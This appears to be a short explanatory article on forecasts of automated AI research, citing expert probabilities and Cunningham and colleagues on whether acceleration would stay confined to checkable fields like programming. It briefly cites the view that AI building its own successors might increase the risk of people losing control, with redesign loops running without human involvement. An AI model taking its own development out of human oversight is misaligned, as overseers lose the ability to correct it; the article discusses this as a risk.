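Forecasts vary, partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that one important measure of AI progress would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while forecasters with strong records gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

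Even if AI research did accelerate, the rest of the economy might not. Cunningham and colleagues think the acceleration could stay confined to work such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The warehouse would then get better software every week but still wait for robots, spare parts and somebody to fit them.

But a loop could be weak and still not need people. Cunningham and colleagues treat whether AI could do the research alone and whether progress would speed up as separate questions. If the difficulty of finding improvements grew faster than AI's ability to find them, progress at a fully automated laboratory would slow down. Anthropic says that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. Slower progress would give people more time to notice a problem, but a redesign loop without people would still determine how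 the next generation of AI behaves.
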